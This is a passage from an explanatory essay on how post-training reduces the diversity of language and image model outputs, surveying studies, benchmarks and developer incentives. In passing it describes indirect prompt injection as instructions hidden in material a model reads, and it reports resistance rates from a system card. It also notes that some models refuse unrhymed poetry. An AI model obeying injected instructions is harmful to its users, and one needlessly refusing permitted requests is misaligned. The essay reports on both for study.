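Much stronger models are also narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, solved 128 of the harder colouring problems in all eight attempts. But the eight attempts produced only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average, and two answers to the same problem gave the same colouring 95 per cent of the time. In another test, with 512 attempts per problem, the number of different solutions levelled off far below the number available. For Python problems with several hundred known solutions, the model found between one and four.

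GPT-5.6 Sol's results don't show that post-training caused the narrowness, because outsiders can't test the model from before post-training. A competent programmer might also write the simplest valid program every time. The researchers acknowledge that counting solutions doesn't measure their worth, but they also tested a situation in which alternatives are useful. They collected eight answers to a problem, removed a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any answer still worked. Models that trained equally often on every solution found so far were more likely to have a valid answer left. This training method also raised accuracy on average, so better performance didn't require losing alternatives.

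### Training on generated data

Developers sometimes use a generator to make training data for another model. They can test such data by training a classifier on generated images alone and measuring its accuracy on real photographs. If every generated golden retriever faces the camera on a blurred lawn, each picture may look flawless, but the classifier won't learn to recognise a wet dog seen from behind. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) notes that image generators can produce realistic single images, but that producing a whole dataset with enough variety for training remains a challenge.

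Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, ran this test on 13 openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025. From each generator they took 500 images for each of 200 categories, using only the category's name as the prompt. They trained a classifier on each set, then tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. These are some of their results:

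| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2023) | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
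| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator produced the most useful training data and one of the newest produced the least useful, though newer models generally score higher on tests of how well an image matches its prompt. The decline is less consistent than Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than both 2023 models in the table. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was almost perfect on more pictures from Qwen-Image, so it had learned to recognise that generator's version of each object.

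Adamkiewicz and colleagues also measured coverage, a metric similar to recall that gives the share of real photographs with a generated image nearby in an embedding space. The generators whose images made poor training data often had low coverage, with many images crowded around a few real ones. Detailed prompts written from real photographs improved coverage and accuracy, especially for generators that had done badly with category names. Those generators could make more varied images than they did by default.

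*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports a similar result with a different classifier and 100 categories. Training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 59.2 per cent accuracy on real photographs, compared with 55.9 for version 2.1 and 52.8 for XL. The paper suggests lower diversity as the reason but does not test this.

These failures may also have causes other than sameness. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that generated images lack realistic texture and fine detail, which classifiers rely on. Part of that problem comes from the component that compresses and reconstructs images. When they passed real photographs through it, accuracy fell from 73.0 per cent to about 70. But the component from Stable Diffusion 1.5 lowered accuracy about as much as the one from Flux, so this step can't explain why newer generators do worse. Short prompts can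 also be ambiguous. A generator that draws a bird for the prompt "crane" will mislead a classifier that has to recognise the machine.

The comparison also doesn't isolate post-training, because the generators differ in architecture and training data. Three pairs in the study come closer, because each consists of a model and a faster version derived from it. The faster version made worse training data in each pair: 10.3 per cent compared with 30.5 for Stable Diffusion XL, 15.0 compared with 28.2 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and 16.1 compared with 19.3 for Flux. But developers made the faster versions for speed rather than to satisfy human preferences, and these versions generated each image in four steps instead of 50. The results show that better-looking images can make worse training data, but not how much preference tuning contributes.

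### Grids of images

Sameness is easier to see in images than in text. Reading sixteen stories takes hours, but a person can look over a grid of sixteen pictures in seconds and notice that they share a face, a pose or a colour scheme. The birthday test on early image generators relied on this ability.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how preference tuning affects images. They tuned FLUX.1 Dev with several methods, using HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. They also built DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts split equally among four categories, which ask for different kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts, and light and colour.

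| Model | Reward | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of light and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

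Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward and had the least variety on all four measures. Its range of styles fell by three-quarters. The example images show nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute this to biases in the reward model, which gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures even when the prompt calls for something else.

Single-image scores detected some of this damage. Flow-GRPO's score on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt specified, fell from 0.663 to 0.517. DivGenBench's prompts specify the variety being tested, so a judge shown a single glossy picture could tell that it didn't match a request for a minimalist one. If the prompt had been only "a portrait of a woman", the same picture would have been acceptable, and only a comparison with other portraits could have shown the problem. The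 benchmark therefore measures across-prompt rather than per-prompt diversity, and its scores also reflect failures to follow instructions.

Higher reward did not always mean less variety. D²-Align, which corrects the reward for the bias the researchers identified, raised the reward and produced slightly more variety than the original model. The researchers designed both the method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. Flow-GRPO also kept more variety when its reward included a measure of how well the picture matches its prompt, with a range of styles of 0.133 instead of 0.044. This suggests that the narrow reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused much of the loss.

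Settings chosen when the images are made can also produce a repetitive grid. Image generators have a guidance setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues kept it low to balance realism with variety. The service that runs a generator may also rewrite short prompts before the model receives them. Differences in guidance or prompt rewriting complicate the common comparison of DALL-E 2 with DALL-E 3. The two are also separate models, so their grids could show a difference in variety but not its cause.

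### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers can have a language model answer a survey as many different people by giving it a description of each one. Any single reply may be plausible, and the average may even be right, even when the replies are far too similar to each other.

Suppose two equally large groups of people rate a policy from 0 to 10. Their averages are 4 and 6, and the standard deviation within each group is 2.4. The variance of all the answers is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their averages:

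2.4² + 1² = 6.76

The overall standard deviation is therefore 2.6. Suppose a model gives every simulated person the average answer for their group. The overall average is still 5 and the gap between the groups is still 2, but the standard deviation is only 1. Group membership accounts for about 15 per cent of the variance among the real people and all of it among the simulated ones. A researcher who relied on the simulation would think members of each group agree completely.

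This invented example shows what the test can detect, not how often current models fail it. A real test needs a human baseline, meaning real people's answers to the same questions, because a narrow spread isn't a mistake on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

If the simulated answers are narrower than the human ones, post-training is only one possible explanation. A low temperature would also narrow them, as would instructions that encourage the model to answer as a typical member of a group. The model may also have learned stereotypes in pretraining. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to give the base model the same descriptions and questions and vary the temperature for both models.

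A matching standard deviation isn't enough to show that a simulation works, because random answers also vary. Choosing uniformly at random among the 11 ratings would produce a standard deviation of about 3.2, larger than that of the real people in the example. The researcher should therefore compare the full distribution of answers within each group, for instance by total variation distance, and check whether simulated answers to different questions are correlated in the same way as real people's answers.

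## Observations of deployed systems and published text

Few developers release the base models behind their leading assistants, so outside researchers usually study the finished products. They collect answers from many companies' models, or examine text that people have published with an AI's help. Such studies cover the systems that people use, but the researchers cannot compare each model with an earlier version of it.

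### Real requests to 25 models

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also tested models on 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, their collection of real users' open-ended requests. They used GPT-4o to select the collection from WildChat, a public set of conversations with ChatGPT, and people confirmed that the 100 test requests were open-ended. They ran more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

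The embedding similarity between a model's 50 answers to the same request, averaged over all pairs, exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, whereas answers to different requests averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of 2 with min-p, a rule that adjusts its cut-off for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence, still left 61 per cent of pairs above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o at 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, those two used several of the same phrases. Two other models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, but both belong to the Qwen family, so the match is weak evidence that models from different companies are similar.

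The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

### One common metaphor and many rare ones

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description. Jiang's team gave them 2,150 answers to the request from 43 models, though not the same set of models as in the plot. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of answers, a thief in 4.5 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. In new answers from 15 more recent models, a river appeared in 80.5 per cent.

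The plot can mislead because two dimensions leave out most of the differences between answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues made similar plots for 12 topics, the two dimensions kept only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation. The current version of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper refers more cautiously to two visually prominent regions.

Answers are more repetitive when one metaphor dominates than when two do. If 90.2 per cent of answers mention a river, both answers will mention one in about 81 per cent of random pairs. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so this example overstates how repetitive the models are in general.

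Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the comparison with answers to different requests. Those answers differ in subject, so any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. For a stricter comparison, they used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition remains after this correction. The lowest averages between models are harder to interpret, because two answers expressing different ideas would also score about 0.71.

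Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a hundred people given the same request might also favour that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdworking site but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Counting claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) avoid similarity thresholds by counting the claims about the world in models' answers. They tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT) on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and historical events in 12 countries. For each topic they used 200 templates drawn from requests people had written, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered every prompt twice, once without sources and once with extracts from web pages,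 which gave about 1.7 million answers in total.

They turned the answers into a diversity score in four steps:

1. A language model split each answer into separate claims, three sentences at a time. This produced about 70 million claims.
2. A program compared each claim with the six most similar ones. It put a claim into an existing group if the claim and at least one member of the group each implied the other. A further step broke up groups that had grown too large.
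3. The researchers randomly discarded claims until the models' samples for a topic were equally complete.
4. They calculated the effective number of claims from the entropy of the group shares, with the same formula that gives 100 for joke generator A.

The third step corrects for the way samples of fixed size understate the gap between varied and narrow models. To estimate how complete a sample is, Wright and colleagues used the number of claims that appear only once. If f₁ of n claims do so, then for a large sample

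coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n

If 2,000 of 10,000 claims appear only once, coverage is about 80 per cent, so the next claim has about a 20 per cent chance of being new.

As a baseline, they ran the top 40 Google results for each topic through the same process. The table shows the average effective number of claims per topic. The first two figures are estimates from a regression across all the models.

| Source | Effective number of claims |
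|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| The same models with extracts from web pages | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied system | 2,621 |
| Top 40 search results | 3,110 |

Search results were 18.7 per cent more varied than the best system's output. Wright and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because the search samples were less complete than the models' samples and more pages would have added more claims. But the pages had many authors, and one would expect 40 authors to vary more than a single model. Like many diversity measures, the score also counts mistakes as variety, and errors in grouping claims can raise it. An automatic check found that about 14 per cent of the similar claims left out of a group belonged in it, so a model that varies its wording may seem to make more distinct claims than it does.

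In every family except Qwen, newer models made more varied claims than older ones for most model sizes. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 improved most on their predecessors, and Wright and colleagues call the overall rise substantial. Within a generation, larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones, which matches what Springer and colleagues found for stories by official assistants. All 27 models had been post-trained, so the improvement could mean either that developers now preserve more variety during post-training or that newer base models know more.

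*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports the opposite trend. It compares models released since 2023 on creative requests, including the 100 from *Artificial Hivemind*, and finds that their answers have grown more similar. Both trends can be real, because Wright and colleagues measured the variety of each model's factual claims, whereas this study compared creative answers across models. Each company's model could be making more varied claims while its stories and slogans become more like those of other companies' models. The choice of measure may also explain some of the difference, since Qiu and colleagues found that different companies' models were converging by one measure and diverging by another.

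### Models and people on creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 language models and to 102 people as a human baseline. Their main comparison uses seven models from different companies. In the alternative uses test, participants list unusual uses for an object such as a fork. In forward flow, they start from a word and write down the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. In the divergent association task, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

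The researchers scored the answers in two ways. Originality, a single-sample score, measures how far one participant's answers are from the starting word or from one another. Distance between participants, a corpus-level score, is the average embedding distance between two people's or two models' answers to the same test item.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
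|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two tests and slightly lower on the third. An examiner who marked each set of answers separately would have thought the two groups about equally creative. But on every test, the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were.

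Wenger and Kenett tested whether a shared style of answering could explain why models' answers vary less than people's. On the alternative uses test, keeping only one-word answers reduced the gap in variety between people and models from 0.28 to 0.14. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible, and offering them $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, compared with 0.738 for people. Five versions of Meta's Llama were about as far apart as models from seven different companies (0.441 compared with 0.445), so switching companies added almost no variety.

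The models in the preprint date from 2024. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reaches the same conclusion. Both versions treat each model as one participant and compare it only with other participants. This shows what might happen if many people asked different chatbots for ideas, but it doesn't measure per-prompt diversity, which is how much one chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary.

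### Reviews of conference papers

Tests and sample requests may not reflect how people use models at work. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. An AI-text detector had labelled 21 per cent of them as fully AI-generated.

Pairs of AI-written reviews of different papers had an average embedding similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for pairs of the remaining reviews. The difference is about 0.29 standard deviations. If both sets of similarities follow bell curves of equal width, a random pair of AI-written reviews is more alike than a random pair of the others about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The effect is small but appears in all 21 subject areas, and it is slightly larger for the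 sections on weaknesses and questions alone.

The method of grouping the reviews could bias the result in either direction. The comparison group includes reviews that people wrote with some help from AI, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. The detector could make the difference look larger, because it recognises AI text by its typical features and may miss unusual AI-written reviews. The ones it caught would then be more alike than AI-written reviews in general.

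Baumann and colleagues found a much larger difference when they had AI agents review 60 of the papers themselves. The agents' reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the conference's reviews. Across different papers, the averages were 0.646 for an agent running on GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for one running on Claude, compared with 0.470 for the conference's reviews. One likely reason is that each agent used the same model and instructions every time, whereas reviewers at the conference chose their own models, wrote their own prompts and may have edited the results.

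The agents also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while no comparable phrase in the conference's reviews reached 1 per cent. The question is reasonable for almost any method, so an author who received it would have no reason to complain.

### Other possible causes of the sameness

These studies show that many assistants give similar answers, but they can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training. Suppose two companies' assistants each compare time to a river in 90 per cent of their answers. The first company's base model already did so 85 per cent of the time, and the second company's only 20 per cent. Post-training added five percentage points in one case and 70 in the other, but testing only the assistants would give the same result for both.

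Shared pretraining data could produce the sameness even without post-training. In heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, Wenger says she expected the models to be alike because they all learn from roughly the same data. If the river is the most common metaphor for time on the web, base models from different companies should also favour it.

Companies also train models on text from other models, which can pass one model's habits to another. Developers often use such text for supervised fine-tuning, as the Olmo team did for Think, so this cause overlaps with post-training. But a base model can pick up the same habits in pretraining, because the web contains a growing amount of AI-written text. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible explanations, and leave the question open.

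The sameness also depends partly on how people prompt the models. Researchers usually send every model the same short request, often with the same standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked instead for surprising or unclichéd metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers they could classify to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that rise could be due to chance. Better prompts did not remove the sameness in this study or in Wenger and Kenett's.

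Researchers can test some of these explanations separately. They can give the same requests to several companies' base models to see how alike the models were before post-training, and vary the prompts and settings to see how much those contribute. The diversity lost between Olmo 3's checkpoints makes post-training a likely contributor to the sameness of commercial assistants, but it doesn't show how much post-training contributes in any of those products.

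### Rival models as a yardstick

Comparing a model with its competitors can reveal that it is unusually repetitive, but not that all the models have lost diversity. If post-training reduced every model's diversity as much as it reduced Olmo 3's, each company that measured its rivals' models would find its own about average.

The same problem affects people who ask a second chatbot to check or broaden the first one's answer. If each independently gives the river metaphor 90 per cent of the time, both will give it in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent if each gave it only 20 per cent of the time. Someone who gets the river metaphor from two companies' models may conclude that it is the obvious choice, when the agreement may only reflect similar training.

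Models can agree in their judgements as well as in what they write. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), who work for the highlighting company Glasp, asked 18 models to rank the sentences in each of 120 web documents by importance. Readers had highlighted passages in the same documents for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, with 14 chosen by each reader or model, two readers shared 4.1 choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7.

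Some of that agreement arises because both models choose sentences from similar parts of a document. After adjusting for sentence position and length, Nakayashiki and Watanabe found an excess agreement of 20 per cent of the chosen sentences between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, compared with 4 per cent between two readers. For two runs of the older GPT-4o, the figure was only 10 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are an extreme pair, since the median for all pairs of models was 9 per cent and the smallest models agreed no more than readers did. The method also raises the models' agreement relative to the readers', because it uses the models' top-ranked sentences but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Treating both in the same way halved the gap between readers and the two leading models.

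In the experiment with AI reviewers of conference papers, the AI reviewers' scores also correlated more with each other (0.49) than with people's scores (0.15). A company that uses a rival's model to judge its own may therefore be measuring preferences that the two models share.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favoured different names when asked to name people in various professions, so consulting several models would turn up some additional answers. Together, however, the models named only 2 to 24 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. Coverage would be low anyway if the researchers collected far fewer answers than the lists have names, but the result shows that comparing models only with each other can miss many people whom none of them names.

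A human baseline avoids the problem only if people wrote the text without a model's help. Wenger and Kenett therefore repeated part of their analysis with human answers from around 2022 or earlier, before such help was common. Those answers were about as varied as the ones they collected themselves. The same check will be harder for subjects on which nobody collected human answers that early.

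## Why developers may give diversity little weight

Diversity loss could persist because developers haven't noticed it, don't mind it, or have tried and failed to prevent it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, and Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, have each offered an explanation. Both are well informed, but they are giving opinions and don't report how any company made its decisions.

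### Two informed opinions

In *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated page on his website, Branwen argues that post-training often greatly improves a model's default outputs, and that people see the improvement at once. The loss of diversity shows only across many outputs, so casual users miss it. Other side effects are subtle, and people struggle to trace them to post-training. He concludes that AI researchers and companies have largely ignored the problem, apparently because they consider it desirable or a minor nuisance.

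His observations are well supported. An LLM judge preferred stories from the final Olmo 3 models to the base model's 97 per cent of the time, and average scores of single outputs can't measure how similar the outputs are to each other. His examples also show why side effects are hard to trace to post-training. Some models refuse to write unrhymed poetry or keep steering it towards rhyme, and some can't produce random numbers. A user who asks for free verse and gets couplets will probably conclude that the model is bad at poetry. Linking the fault to post-training requires testing the version of the model from before that stage, which few developers release.

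The conclusion about motives has less evidence behind it, which Branwen acknowledges by writing "apparently." Many researchers have now studied the problem, so his charge against them no longer holds. He also mentions that models trained on ChatGPT's text can pick up its narrow habits, which can happen whatever their developers think of diversity.

In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that samples from language models are "silently collapsed". He was explaining why a model gets worse if it trains for too long on its own reflections. If you ask a model to think about a book chapter, he said, one response looks reasonable, but ten responses are all the same. He also thought ChatGPT had only about three jokes.

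Of his two examples, the loss of diversity is easier to notice in the jokes. Someone who asked the ChatGPT of 2023 for three jokes would have seen a repeat about one time in five, so a persistent user would soon have noticed. The loss is harder to notice in reflections on a chapter, because few people ask for ten of them and read them side by side.

Patel asked why simple remedies, such as training a model to keep its distribution wider, had not solved the problem. Karpathy guessed that they don't work well in practice, since the models are still collapsed. That inference assumes that developers have seriously tried them. He thought the real reason was probably that most tasks people want models to do don't require diversity. He added that variety is harder to work with and evaluate, and may not be the source of most of the value.

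Karpathy thought the loss was harmful. A model may give many writers the same suggestions without their noticing, and developers who use it to generate training data get too narrow a set. "Possibly the labs should try harder," he said. He added that he had not run the relevant experiments, and said at another point that the leading companies are too closed for outsiders to know what they are doing. He gave no count of tasks to support the word "most".

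### What release documents report

The results that companies publish with a new model give some idea of what they want customers to notice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, its benchmarks included Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex command-line tasks on which the model scored 66.4 per cent, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). On GDPval-AA v2.1, which covers work from 44 occupations, it had an Elo rating of 1,846, a summary of its head-to-head results. A model that approached each task the same way every time could do as well on both benchmarks as one that found many approaches.

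Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a test in which the company asked the model to cut loading times across a web app. The model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. Anthropic cites the test to show that the model is good at fixing inefficient software, though an evaluator could also have compared the 39 successful solutions with one another. Another test compared single outputs from several Claude models. Each built a game from a single prompt, and Opus 5.5 scored highest for graphics and polish.

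The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model covers chemical, biological and cyber risks, responses to harmful requests, even-handedness on political prompts and resistance to malicious instructions. For most of these, a developer would want the model to behave the same way every time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a safety overview, followed by tests of unsafe requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the figures in these sections are shares of responses that meet OpenAI's safety policies or withstand an attack. None measures how much the model's answers vary, though these sections are only the first part of a long document.

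One of the jailbreak tests does judge many outputs together. An automated attacker can try repeatedly and adjust its approach, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. If it fails each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

(1 − q)^n

OpenAI's test fails a model for one lapse in n attempts, the reverse of pass@k, which gives credit for one success in k. OpenAI can evidently draw many outputs for a single case, and here it uses them to test consistency.

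Other developers' releases only partly fit the same pattern. Google DeepMind cites Arena votes for Gemma 4, and those votes also compare single answers. The Allen Institute published Olmo 3's checkpoints, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure its diversity stage by stage.

### Incentives that favour the single answer

Developers gain votes by improving individual answers. On the usual Elo scale, a model that wins 54 per cent of votes against its predecessor gains about 28 points, whether its next hundred answers are varied or identical. Typicality bias may even favour the more predictable model.

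Training rewards have the same limitation, even when the software already has several answers to compare. A common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates a group of answers to each prompt, scores each one and subtracts the group's average. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely. Suppose all six answers in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, but five use the same solution. The average is also 1, so training favours none of them. Patel suggested to Karpathy that reinforcement learning actively penalises creativity. It does if creative attempts fail more often, but in this example the unusual solution gains and loses nothing by being different.

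Measuring per-prompt diversity also takes more work than measuring quality. An evaluator can estimate average quality from one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, but collecting 16 answers per prompt means generating 16,000. Pairing answers from the same prompt gives 120,000 pairs, which a program can compare quickly but people can't. The extra computing is modest for short answers, and GRPO generates groups of answers anyway, but long tasks require much more. Mynavi News describes an internal test in which Opus 5.5 took 9.5 hours to translate the program HAProxy from one programming language to another. Sixteen runs would take 152 hours of machine time.

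Even a developer willing to measure diversity would have no agreed target. OpenAI marks the tables in its system card "higher is better", but that label would be wrong for a plain diversity score, because random text would score highest. A manager can interpret a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent. It is much less clear whether a fall in the effective number of answers from 3.4 to 1.8, the average for Olmo 3, should delay a release, particularly if some of the lost answers were bad.

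The harm from sameness is also spread thinly over many people. Suppose a chatbot suggests the same name to 20 per cent of the people who ask it to name a café. Each owner gets a good name and has no reason to complain. If five café owners in one town ask, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least two get that name. An owner who later sees it on another café will probably suspect coincidence or copying, so the developer doesn't get complaints about post-training.

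Diversity loss also harms developers themselves, because they train models on generated text. Karpathy described letting that text lose its variety as "shooting ourselves in the foot." A company that relies on such text therefore has a commercial reason to measure diversity, even if its customers never ask about it.

### Failures that nobody has set up a measure for

In *Evaluation Blindness*, a preprint from August 2026, Priyanka Bajaj studies systems that are failing while every measurement in use looks normal. Bajaj calls this blindness structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, so detecting it requires a new kind of information. The blindness is incidental if a suitable measure exists but nobody has deployed it.

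Mode collapse is one of the preprint's four case studies from training. The reward rises, the KL divergence settles, and each output scores well, while the outputs become less varied. Bajaj argues this case from earlier literature and doesn't measure it in a model. The preprint does cite Pandey (2026), who studied AI agents in use and found that accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. This shows that accuracy scores can miss a large loss of diversity, but it doesn't link the loss to post-training.

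Bajaj describes all four training cases as structural. But mode collapse looks incidental by the preprint's definitions, because Bajaj lists a test of output diversity as the way to detect it, and a developer has all the outputs needed to run that test.

Whether the blindness is structural or incidental depends on the observer. Of the two joke generators described earlier, A has 100 jokes and B has three of the same jokes. Someone who hears one of the shared jokes can't tell which generator it came from, however carefully they study it, so their blindness is structural. The same would be true of a million listeners who each heard one joke and never compared them. A developer who can draw a thousand jokes from each generator could notice the difference, so the developer's blindness is incidental.

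Developers can detect the loss, but they could reasonably say that doing so isn't worth the trouble for the tasks they care about.

### When sameness is an advantage

For many requests, a user wants the same answer every time. Dhingra gives the example of asking for the capital of France, where the wording can vary freely but any variation in substance is an error. In mathematics and code, several methods may be acceptable, but the result has to be right. In safety, Dhingra treats any departure from the prescribed behaviour as a failure.

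An attacker who can keep trying benefits from any variety in how a model responds, so even rare departures from its usual behaviour can matter a great deal. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI reports that the share of queries in which the model resisted such attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with Astra. If attempts were independent, a model with the lower rate would withstand 100 of them in a row about 2 per cent of the time, and one with the higher rate about 81 per cent of the time.

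A single request can call for both sameness and variety. Dhingra argues that when someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the model should always agree with the medical evidence and never suggest a dangerous dose, but should offer a range of treatments. Answers should also vary between users to suit their tastes, but each user expects the model to keep to the preferences they have already expressed in a conversation. Dhingra classifies tasks by reasoning about them and does not count how often people bring each kind to a model.

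The work that companies advertise fits Karpathy's guess about where the value lies. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promotes the model's coding and quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, who praises its legal work for separating documents from established records and exposing unsupported assumptions. A lawyer who asked the same question twice would worry if the model reached two different conclusions.

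A developer can defend a narrow default even for creative requests. Suppose a model can write one slogan that nearly everyone rates 9 and twenty others that they rate 8. If each user sees only one slogan, varying the default gives most users a slightly worse one. A company that tries to serve each customer as well as possible would therefore give everyone the slogan rated 9.

That argument works only if an answer is worth as much when others have the same one, which is rarely true of slogans, names or stories. It also assumes that people agree about which answer is best, but they disagreed on many of the open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind*.

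Users who want variety can often ask for several options. Zhang et al. and Springer et al. both found that this helps, though in the second study assistants were still less varied than their base models. Users also have to suspect that the first answer is common before they think to ask.

A list of options helps each user more than it helps users as a group. Suppose a chatbot gives every café owner the same five names, and five owners in one town each pick one at random. Each owner has a real choice, but there is a 96 per cent chance that at least two will pick the same name. To avoid that, the lists have to differ from one user to the next.

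### Whether variety has to cost quality

The case for accepting sameness would be weaker if developers could keep both variety and quality. Springer and colleagues' annotation method came close for stories, but it works best when the developer prepares for it in pretraining. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA that starts from a model that has already been through post-training. Its main tests used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, training works as follows:

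1. The model answers the prompt six times, each time with a different short instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
2. A reward model scores the quality of each answer.
3. The software compares each score with a threshold based on five answers that the original model gave to the same prompt. An answer below the threshold gets no credit for being different.
4. Each answer that passes earns extra reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five.
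5. The software deducts reward for excessive length, the wrong language or faulty formatting, then trains the model with GRPO.

The distance in step 4 is

dᵢ = the smallest value of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)] / 2 over the other answers j

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. Return to the group of six correct answers, five of them the same, and suppose all six pass the threshold with equal quality scores. The five matching answers have a distance of zero and the sixth does not, so the sixth now has the highest reward. After GRPO subtracts the average, the sixth answer's score is five times as far above zero as each of the others is below it.

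When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original gave 18. The next table shows results with the roles switched on for three sets of open-ended tasks. Each set has its own quality scale, so quality scores are comparable only within a set.

| Task | Written reasoning | Effective number of answers, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
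| Creative requests (NoveltyBench) | Off | 2.36 to 4.19 | 4.58 to 5.47 |
| Creative requests (NoveltyBench) | On | 2.67 to 7.63 | 4.90 to 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses (HypoBench) | Off | 1.91 to 4.91 | 4.03 to 3.80 |
| Scientific hypotheses (HypoBench) | On | 2.05 to 8.06 | 3.93 to 3.71 |
| Ideas for research papers (PreScience) | Off | 1.94 to 2.10 | 4.25 to 3.96 |
| Ideas for research papers (PreScience) | On | 1.83 to 2.10 | 3.79 to 3.68 |

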